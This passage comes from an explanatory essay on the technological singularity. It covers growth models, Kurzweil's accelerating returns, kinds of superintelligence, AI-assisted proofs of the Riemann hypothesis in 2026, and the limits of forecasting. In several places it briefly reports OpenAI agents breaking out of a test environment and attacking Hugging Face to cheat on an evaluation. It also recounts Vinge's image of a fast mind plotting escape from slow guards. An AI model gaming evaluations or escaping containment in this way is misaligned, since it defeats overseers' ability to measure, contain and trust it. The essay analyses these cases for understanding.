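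The near-certainty holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt it. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and used it to predict the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions, so the industrial revolution was a bigger jump than earlier history implied. The long acceleration may have been a few separate jumps that a smooth curve happens to fit. All four figures since 1990 came out low, because growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) likewise finds that world output stopped following a hyperbola around 1950 and has since settled into exponential growth.

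The gap between the curve and the real economy is already wide. The curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by less than 4% a year on average.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either, because the time new inventions take to spread is enough to rule it out. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, output explodes and then collapses. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than textbook models of steady growth suggest, and that if another explosion happens, AI is its most plausible cause.

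### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is close to Roodman's, but he bases it on the history of technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology, like biological evolution, speeds up because the results of each stage help create the next. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade of this century moved at twice the 2000 rate, the second at four times, and so on, the century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

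His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much calculating speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. They belong to five successive technologies:

- electromechanical calculators, like those used for the 1890 US census;
- relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes;
- vacuum tubes;
- single transistors;
- integrated circuits, the chips that Moore's law describes.

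Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as engineers exhaust the method. But each time one technology reached its limit, another took over, so the combined curve kept rising and even steepened. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

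Kurzweil then compared this curve with the human brain, which he estimated performs 20 million billion calculations a second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. He knew that hardware alone would not produce intelligence, and thought engineers would probably get the software by scanning brains and copying their design. His better-known predictions are human-level AI in 2029 and a merger of humans with AI in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying the merger will multiply people's intelligence a billionfold. He kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, although developers had by then built language models without copying a brain.

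Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, is among the critics who say that Kurzweil chose milestones that suit his case and mistook S-curves for exponentials. The first criticism concerns his longer history, in which the gaps between milestones keep shrinking from the first cells through the wheel to the World Wide Web. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, and if a list includes as many milestones from the last hundred years as from the ten thousand before, the gaps will shrink whatever the true pace of change. A list for aviation alone might show the opposite, since, as Roodman notes, the first moon landing and the jumbo jet are both half a century old. Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book by combining fifteen lists made by other people, and the gaps still shrank. This answers the charge that he picked the milestones himself, but all fifteen lists can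 share the same bias towards the recent past.

Critics object that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so a rising line cannot show that growth will continue. Kurzweil replied that individual technologies level off but the series of technologies does not, and that computing had already changed technology four times without slowing down. The record of computing up to 2001 supports him, but it does not guarantee that a sixth technology will arrive in time, and it is weak evidence about fields with no such record, such as housing or transport. He also argued that the physical limits on computing are too distant to matter this century. That may be true, but growth can slow long before it reaches a physical limit, as population growth did.

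Even in his own equations, the acceleration of computing depends on people putting in more and more resources. He assumed that computer power rises in proportion to knowledge of how to build computers, and that computers add to this knowledge in proportion to their power. These two assumptions alone give ordinary exponential growth. To match the steepening curve, he had to add a third, that spending on computing also grows exponentially.

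### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much more research effort it has taken to sustain technological growth. They treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Chip density has grown at a roughly constant rate since the early 1970s, as Moore's law describes. But sustaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so each contributes less than an eighteenth as much to it. The economists found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity in the other industries, products and firms they examined.

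Not everyone thinks this means ideas are harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, which puts the number of researchers at 25 times its earlier level, points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would therefore add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, and 25 times as many researchers seems a modest requirement for that. On this view, it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal and anything slower as a decline.

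The objection is fair about the word "harder", but a singularity through accelerating progress needs the percentage rate to rise, and here it took an 18-fold increase in effort to keep the rate level. Throughout this period, engineers used each generation of computers to help design the next, but this feedback was too weak to remove the need for the extra people.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

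Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes two facts that seem to conflict. World output has grown much faster in modern times than over most of the last 10,000 years, yet output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the Internet all arrived in those 150 years without raising that rate. Davidson argues that the same theory can explain both facts if it accounts for falling birth rates.

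A more general version of Kremer's equation, which the economist Charles Jones proposed, shows how:

(dA/dt)/A = gN / A^(1 − φ)

If φ is 1, this is Kremer's original equation. If φ is below 1, each 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last, so a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth. Steady growth then needs a steadily growing population. For example, if φ is 0.5 and the population grows by 2% a year, technology improves by 4% a year. So growth in the advanced economies could stay constant even as research got harder, because the number of researchers kept rising.

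Ideas may have been getting harder to find in the distant past too, without preventing acceleration. Kremer showed that even if every invention added the same fixed amount to technology, so that φ was 0, population growth would still have sped up, because better technology supported more people, who made more inventions. This feedback ended in the twentieth century, when extra output stopped producing extra people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* similarly argues that these models are consistent with growth not having risen since 1880, yet predict faster-than-exponential growth if more output leads to more people again.

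AI could restore the feedback loop without a rise in birth rates. If AI systems could do research as well as people, the size of the research workforce would depend on the number of chips and how efficiently the software used them. Ord shows that better software would then increase the number of researchers, as having more children did in Kremer's model. Companies could also spend their profits on more chips, and building a data centre takes much less time than raising a child to become a scientist. Growth would accelerate again only if this workforce expanded fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, as the human population did for most of the last ten thousand years.

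## What counts as superhuman intelligence

AI could restart the feedback loop of earlier history by adding researchers, even if none of them were cleverer than a good human scientist. Good and Vinge instead had in mind a machine that outthinks everyone. People call both superhuman, but a huge workforce and a brilliant mind are useful for different things, and one may arrive long before the other.

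### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguished three ways in which a mind could far exceed ours:

- A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

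Vinge had drawn a similar line in 1993. He called a human-level mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and a mind of a better kind "strong superhumanity". He imagined running a dog's mind very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He thought too many people pictured the future in terms of the weak version, but he also found it hard to say what the strong version would be like. This is a real difficulty with the idea, because there is no agreed test for a better kind of mind, whereas speed can be measured.

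Even the weak version of superhuman intelligence would be formidable. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does. In one week of the guards' time, he would have the equivalent of about 19,000 years to plan his escape.

An AI that reached human level would probably be ahead of people in several of these ways at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, lists the advantages of running on a computer. An AI system can read several books in seconds, and think faster or longer if it gets more compute. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can move to a better machine, copy itself exactly, along with everything it has learned, and pass its experience directly to other copies. All these advantages grow as computing improves, and people have no equivalent for most of them.

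Brains may still have some advantages over machines, such as using energy more efficiently. Genewein and colleagues also describe machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that people benefit from communicating slowly. Because they can share so little information, they have to form deep, simple models of the world. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may never form such models because it may not need them. Language models learn from human writing, which already contains many of these abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

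### Which kind would be enough for a singularity

A chess engine is far better at chess than any person, but it changes almost nothing outside chess. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman at virtually everything people do. That definition excludes AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

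A chess engine could not start a singularity because getting better at chess does not help it build a better chess engine. Its narrowness is not quite the reason, since a program that could only design better AI systems would be just as narrow and could still set off Good's loop.

A good human researcher whose mind ran a thousand times faster would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks, doing the thinking of a thousand people without any need to coordinate them. In mathematics or programming, where most of the work is thinking, this might well make progress too fast for anyone else to follow. In biology, the same researcher would start an experiment that takes a day and then wait what felt like almost three years for the result.

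Hutter argued that speeding up a mind is equivalent to slowing down the world around it. The mind can think longer about each thing it observes, which should improve its decisions, but it observes less for every hour of thought. There is probably a limit to how much a mind can learn from a little information, however long it thinks. If the mind and its surroundings sped up equally, as they might in a simulated world, nobody inside would notice any change. Hutter therefore warned that an explosion of speed could happen without an explosion of intelligence.

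The population history in Kremer's study suggests that more researchers produce faster progress even if none of them is smarter. But a million copies of one competent researcher would share the same training and blind spots, so many of them might try the same thing and fail in the same way. Hutter accepted that a larger society produces more inventions per year but was unsure that it becomes more intelligent. An ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but it isn't obvious that a colony a million times larger would be cleverer still, and committees do not reliably make better decisions as they grow.

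Genewein and colleagues count millions of copies of an AI system as one superintelligence if together they can reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The copies must do this in perhaps a tenth of the time. The human team may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise it could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. A million copies of a competent researcher might well pass on problems that divide into many small parts, but they could still fail on a problem that needs a single insight none of them can have.

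In the journal *Science* in March 2026, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that intelligence is fundamentally social, so the usual picture of a singularity as one godlike mind is misleading. If they are right, how well large groups of AI agents and people work together matters more than how clever any single model is. Hutter's doubt about colonies would then be more important, because somebody would have to find a way to organise the agents so that adding more of them keeps improving the results.

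Even a qualitatively smarter mind might be unable to design anything better than itself, so it would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. A singularity driven by self-improvement therefore depends less on how a system surpasses humans than on whether it speeds up the research that produces the next system.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Describing minds as above or below the human level assumes that intelligence can be placed on a single scale. But a brilliant mathematician may be a poor judge of people, and pocket calculators have outperformed people at arithmetic for decades. If intelligence is a set of separate abilities, "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning, and it is unclear what would increase in an intelligence explosion.

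One way to answer this is to build a scale. Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which includes a rule for handing out rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of K(μ) halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

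This formula gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1, but the ranking depends on how skills are weighted. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at mathematics and 0.3 at running errands, while another scores 0.6 at both. If the two skills count equally, the systems tie, so a slight change in the weights determines which one ranks as more intelligent. Nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the formula to explain what more general intelligence means, not to score today's models. They also expect real systems to have "jagged" abilities, with some far above the human level and others below it.

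A better answer does without a single scale. In Hutter's summary, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids the problem by arguing that many particular abilities correlate with something like intelligence, and that those abilities might explode, so intelligence might too. Good's argument needs even less, only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It doesn't matter whether that machine can also judge people, unless designing machines requires it.

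I think this rescues the argument, at a price.

The case for an intelligence explosion depends on what AI research involves. If it involves judging which questions matter, or keeping a long project on course without supervision, then a machine that does either poorly could be held back, even if it does the rest well.

### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decision in every situation but needs infinite compute, gets the highest score in Legg and Hutter's formula. Intelligence therefore has a maximum on this scale, which seems at first to rule out an intelligence explosion.

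Hutter used games to show why intelligence may have an upper limit. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that a child can learn, and more intelligence cannot improve on it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it takes so much calculation that programs can only get closer to it. A limit would prevent an intelligence explosion only if people were already near it. In that case, superhuman machines would differ from us mainly in speed and knowledge, and people could record what the machines did and follow it in slow motion.

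He doubted that humans are so close to the upper limit of intelligence, though he could not rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and the difference is not just speed. He saw no good reason for that series to stop with us. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. But they stress that a superintelligence would still be bound by the laws of physics and the limits of computation, and they do not assume that it could cure ageing or repair the climate. These limits rule out infinite intelligence but leave plenty of room for a technological singularity.

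### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI is already superhuman at something difficult. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the series of AI results to May 2026, when an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known question about distances between points. Six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

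The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every complex number at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the primes are spread out about as evenly as they could be. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and had proved many other results by assuming it.

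Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments. A small program called a kernel checks that each step in a Lean proof follows from the rules of logic. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

1. Experts had already confirmed that the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is correct.
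2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, some from outside contributors and in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why the final check of Claude's proof can be trusted even though a computer program does it. Claude works statistically and can make mistakes, while the program that checks the proof, called a kernel, follows fixed rules. A bug in one kernel is also unlikely to appear in another that someone else wrote in a different language. The proof can therefore be right even if Claude is unreliable.

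These checks do not help anyone understand the proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, specialists say the outline Alpöge posted makes no sense to them and they take the result seriously only because of the Lean code. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said nobody fully understands the proof yet, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, has not decided whether to pay.

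People have got further with a weaker result from October, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI released along with hundreds of other results. It restricts the zeros less than the full hypothesis does, but implies most of the same consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists have worked through the proof and found that it introduces no new concepts, but combines well-known ideas in a way that surprised them.

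*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians have also written up and extended OpenAI's October result on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method takes about n^3 steps to multiply two grids with n rows and n columns, so doubling n takes eight times as many steps. The best previous method had an exponent of about 2.37, so doubling n took about 5.2 times as many. OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4, which reduces this to about 4.8 times. Bauschard points out that AI systems spend much of their time multiplying matrices. But earlier record-breaking methods saved time only on grids far too large for anyone to use, and a lower exponent does not by itself make a method faster on smaller ones.

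OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is less settled. OpenAI says its model proved that the equations sometimes predict an infinite speed, which is impossible in a real fluid. According to Scientific American, the company also says that Lean has certified the proof. Many people find the proof credible, but it has no formal recognition yet, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November. Google's AI agents have posted six further papers, including one on factoring whole numbers. No outside expert had checked the six papers when Bauschard wrote about them in late November.

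### What kind of superiority this is

The results are easier to verify than to classify. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, which resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Buckmaster said that OpenAI's proof followed the route he and Alpöge were already taking, and that the company started after learning of their work. OpenAI denies wrongdoing, but the dispute leaves it unclear how much of the idea came from the machine.

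The quasi-Riemann proof could be the work of a system that has read everything and never tires of trying combinations. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that people had toyed with many of the proof's ingredients without managing to put them together. But plenty of great human proofs also consist of known ideas that nobody had combined before. Keating's first impression was that the full Riemann proof works quite differently. Mathematicians can't yet tell whether it contains a new idea that they could not have reached themselves. If they find one, it will be the best evidence so far of a better kind of mind.

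Alessandro Maria Masullo has independently written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and other mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, people could solve the problem without AI, and Claude's advantage was mostly speed.

Claude had help from Alpöge, who says he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then went beyond his own knowledge of some of the mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, his expertise was probably necessary. This resembles another of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, in which people and computers work so closely that the team outperforms either alone. Vinge expected that route to be easier than building a superhuman machine, and guessed in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good computer could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

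### Far above people in some work and below them in other work

Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had a huge stock of enriched uranium. He said people had named this problem in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI takes his view seriously but suggests an alternative in which the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so the same models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

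This sort of unevenness is likely because mistakes are easier to catch in some tasks than in others. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. It will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. In Lean, the checker rejects a bad step at once and the agent can try again, so a model that is often wrong can still produce millions of correct lines. A wedding plan has no such checker, and a mistake in booking the caterer may go unnoticed until the day of the wedding. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can grade the answers. The Riemann proof is therefore much stronger evidence about work with a reliable checker than about work without one.

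Even in mathematics, proving theorems is only part of the job. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that an author also takes responsibility for a result and answers questions about it. He does not think a language model can do all of this. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, noted in September that researchers had begun using Lean to claim a theorem before writing an explanation people could read.

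Unreliable behavior makes an AI system hard to trust with long projects, but it does not show that the system lacks intelligence. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had the skill to break in, but they used it to try to cheat on an evaluation. Legg and Hutter's definition counts only the reward an agent obtains, so finding a clever way to cheat could even raise the agent's score.

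None of this amounts to superhuman intelligence in the general sense. Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, requires superhuman ability in AI research, not in every field. Only some of that research can be checked automatically. A program can measure whether new code runs faster or a new model makes fewer errors, but it can't verify in advance which experiment is worth a month of computing.

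## What it means for change to be beyond human prediction

Vinge first met the limits of prediction while writing fiction. He once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reprints the passage where Vinge recalled the rejection and applied its lesson to history. He wrote that once people create minds greater than their own, extrapolation will break down and the world will pass beyond human understanding.

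The argument behind this has four steps:

1. To predict exactly what a mind will choose, a person has to find the same choice that the mind would find.
2. Anyone who could do that every time could copy those choices and perform just as well.
3. So nobody can reliably predict the exact choices of a mind that outperforms every human.
4. Once such minds make the inventions and decisions that shape events, nobody can predict events either.

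One objection to the first three steps is that Deep Blue was only a program, so a patient person could have found its exact move by working through its calculations on paper. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* considers this case. But that person would be playing at Deep Blue's level, as the argument requires. They would also be far too slow, since Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

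The fourth step is weaker, because it goes from a mind's choices to their results, and results are often much easier to predict.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Suppose a beginner watches Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The beginner can't tell the two apart by their moves and would guess the same move for either of them in any position. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what it then means for the beginner to believe that Kasparov is the better player. He answers that the belief lets the beginner predict how the game will end.

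He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't say which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is sure enough of arriving that he gets into the car. Astronomers usually predict where the planets will be by calculating their paths step by step, but predicting the arrival at the airport doesn't require knowing any of the steps, or even the starting point. It does require knowing that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the city well enough to follow it.

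Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped start, uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this combination of less confidence about a mind's actions and more confidence about their outcome. A thought experiment on the site shows how it differs from plain ignorance. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its opponent estimates the probability of each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the opponent should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

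A surprising move also has a different likely explanation in each game. If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought had a 1% chance, it has probably seen something the opponent missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, even the moves become predictable.

### What still constrains the future

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Brin, Broderick and colleagues reprinted several of the replies in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (2013).

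Nick Bostrom objected that calling the singularity unpredictable is a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot know much about the world after the singularity, however hard they try. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to steer the singularity towards a good result, since no action would have foreseeable consequences.

Bostrom thought some predictions were fairly safe. A superintelligence would probably spread into space as an expanding sphere, at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour. And a superintelligence would reshape the world to satisfy particular values if its builders succeeded in giving it those values.

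The prediction about values is the airport argument on a larger scale, and it too depends on knowing the goal. Developers don't write a language model's goals into its code, as Deep Blue's programmers did. Training strengthens whatever led to success, which may not be what the developers wanted. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face to get a better evaluation result, which OpenAI had not intended. Bostrom also accepted that people might know a machine's values and still be unable to work out what kind of world would best satisfy those values.

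Vinge had compared people trying to understand such minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already have general theories of minds and computation. He expected the future to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has, with no sharp wall. In the email debate that followed (selections in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the computer scientist Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people in the few ways that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches have lived off humans for thousands of years.

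A cockroach's model of people shows that a mind can predict some of what a far more intelligent mind does. This is not very comforting, because that model doesn't help the cockroach foresee a new insecticide.

In his reply, Vinge made a more modest claim than the "opaque wall" of his 1993 essay. He said that superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and that this left him free to speculate about them. He thought the most likely outcome was a very fast takeoff spread across many small computing devices, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that forecasting is useless.

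Trends can be predictable even when the events behind them are not. In the early 1970s nobody could have listed the inventions that would keep chips improving, but anyone who extended Moore's law would have had a good idea of how dense chips would be decades later. Researchers have similarly used scaling laws to predict the error of larger language models before training them. But trends are most reliable while their causes stay the same, and superhuman researchers would greatly change what drives progress.

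### From outside and from inside

Whether a change is predictable also depends on who is observing it. Hutter imagined a society of software minds running on ever faster computers and asked what ordinary people outside it would see.

At first, people outside the society could record its activity and study it in slow motion. But if it runs a thousand times as fast as they do, following one day of it takes them almost three years, so they fall further behind every day. Eventually their recording equipment can't keep up either, and they can monitor only coarse statistics. Hutter adds that an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. He doubts that the people outside would still recognise what they saw as intelligence.

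If software minds and the world they live in sped up together, progress would seem to them to go at its normal pace while the universe outside slowed down. Hutter calls this the reverse of falling into a black hole, where an astronaut reaches the singularity in a finite time by their own watch, but a distant observer never sees them cross the horizon. In his mathematical version of a technological singularity, the people outside reach the singularity in a finite time, while the minds inside live through an infinite future before it.

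A society could be beyond human prediction and still be predictable to the minds living in it. They might find the next year no harder to predict than people do now.

The comparison with noise applies to the society's internal messages, but much less to its effects on everyone else. The society would need chips and electricity, and outsiders could measure its use of both and project future use. Hutter himself thought some general features might be foreseeable. For example, in a society of competing minds, those that sought more computing resources would tend to outlast those that did not, whatever their original goals.

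### Unpredictable in detail, in kind or in timing

A change is unpredictable in detail if people know roughly what is coming but not its exact form. For example, mathematicians who followed AI in 2026 could expect it to prove important theorems but could not predict the proofs. A change is unpredictable in kind if it doesn't fit any category that people had considered. It is unpredictable in timing if people know what to expect but not when.

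Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses chess to distinguish surprising details from surprising kinds of action. A strong program's moves will keep surprising a novice, but the novice knows that it won't knock the board over. An AI agent with internet access has more options. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, they did something much like knocking over the board. But AI safety researchers had warned for years that AI systems might cheat on tests or escape from them, so even the breakout was surprising mainly in its details and timing.

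People were bad at predicting when AI would arrive long before AI could do much. *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of past predictions, supports the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. It found no evidence for another joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die. It also found that no group of forecasters stood out, so expertise did not seem to help. Since these mistakes came before any superhuman mind existed, bad timing alone is no evidence for Vinge's argument, which requires kinds of events that people can't foresee.

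### A horizon that can be measured

A point beyond which nothing can be predicted is hard to test for, but forecasters can measure how far ahead their forecasts still do better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. This distance is called the forecast horizon. In *FAI FAQ draft*, a forum discussion of the singularity, one commenter suggested that the horizon might be the limit of a "shrinking predictability timescale". On this view, forecasters might be able to predict ten years ahead, then five, then one, and the singularity comes when they can't predict far enough ahead to prepare.

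AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives an example of a horizon that can be calculated. Each time a pinball hits one of the round disks on its table, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. If the uncertainty starts at a size e and a forecast becomes useless when it reaches the size of a disk, D, the number of bounces that anyone can predict is

n = log(D/e) / log 5

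Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5^12, or about 244 million, enough to turn the width of an atom into the width of a disk. Measuring the ball's position five times as precisely makes only one more bounce predictable, and nobody, including a superintelligence, could measure it to within less than the width of an atom.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Neil Lawrence on forecasting in general, saying that beyond some time frame things become "too misty to compute". He thinks this also limits intelligence, because planning far ahead requires predicting far ahead. That would make superhuman minds less powerful, and perhaps easier to understand, in any field where small errors grow quickly.

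The pinball example also shows that a horizon can shrink for a reason unrelated to Vinge's argument. If everything on the table ran ten times as fast, the twelve bounces would take a tenth of the time, so the horizon would be shorter in seconds but would still be twelve bounces long. Likewise, if AI made research ten times as fast, people who can now see ten years ahead might see only one year ahead, but that year would contain as much change as ten years do now. Vinge's argument implies that people would also foresee less of the change itself, which acceleration alone would not cause.

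To test whether the horizon is shrinking, forecasters would have to answer the same kinds of question every year, equally far in advance. If it is shrinking, their advantage over the baseline would disappear at shorter and shorter lead times, and results would fall outside their 90% ranges far more than one time in ten. Errors that always run in the same direction are weaker evidence, because forecasters who notice that they keep guessing too low can guess higher next time. Important events that nobody had thought to ask about would also be evidence, though they are difficult to score.

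AI could also help people predict further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with human ones. In 2026 it asked superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, when AI would beat them on the benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report gave a very different picture from FRI's published summary. The company expects the best forecasts to come from superforecasters working with AI. If so, people who use AI could become able to predict further ahead even as the future becomes harder to predict for those without it.

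### One year ahead

The best recent test began around the end of 2024, when the website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people about where AI would be a year later. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened. The last column of the table shows how far off a forecast of no change would have been.

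| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result | Forecast error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
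| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14.4bn | $25.7bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

The forecasters beat the no-change baseline on all five benchmarks, so their horizon for this kind of question was at least a year. But that baseline is easy to beat in a field that changes this fast, and a simple trend line would have been a harder test.

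The forecasters also beat the baseline on revenue, although they predicted only about half the true figure. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting value. Epoch AI estimates that the actual starting value was about $6.4 billion, but even if forecasters had started there and expected revenue to triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. They would have predicted public concern more accurately by assuming it would not change.

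Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average here is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

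A fourth question, about persuasion, went unanswered because OpenAI dropped that category during the year. This is a small example of unpredictability in kind, since the forecasters had not expected the category to disappear.

### Several years ahead

Forecasts over longer periods have mostly been too low. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts and superforecasters to predict the best AI scores in June 2025 on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). FRI reports that AI experts assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the actual results, and that superforecasters underestimated progress even more. None of these results was very surprising by itself. AI tends to improve on many tests at once, so the three underestimates count as little more than one. In another FRI study, most biosecurity experts thought AI would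 not reach a critical level of ability until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

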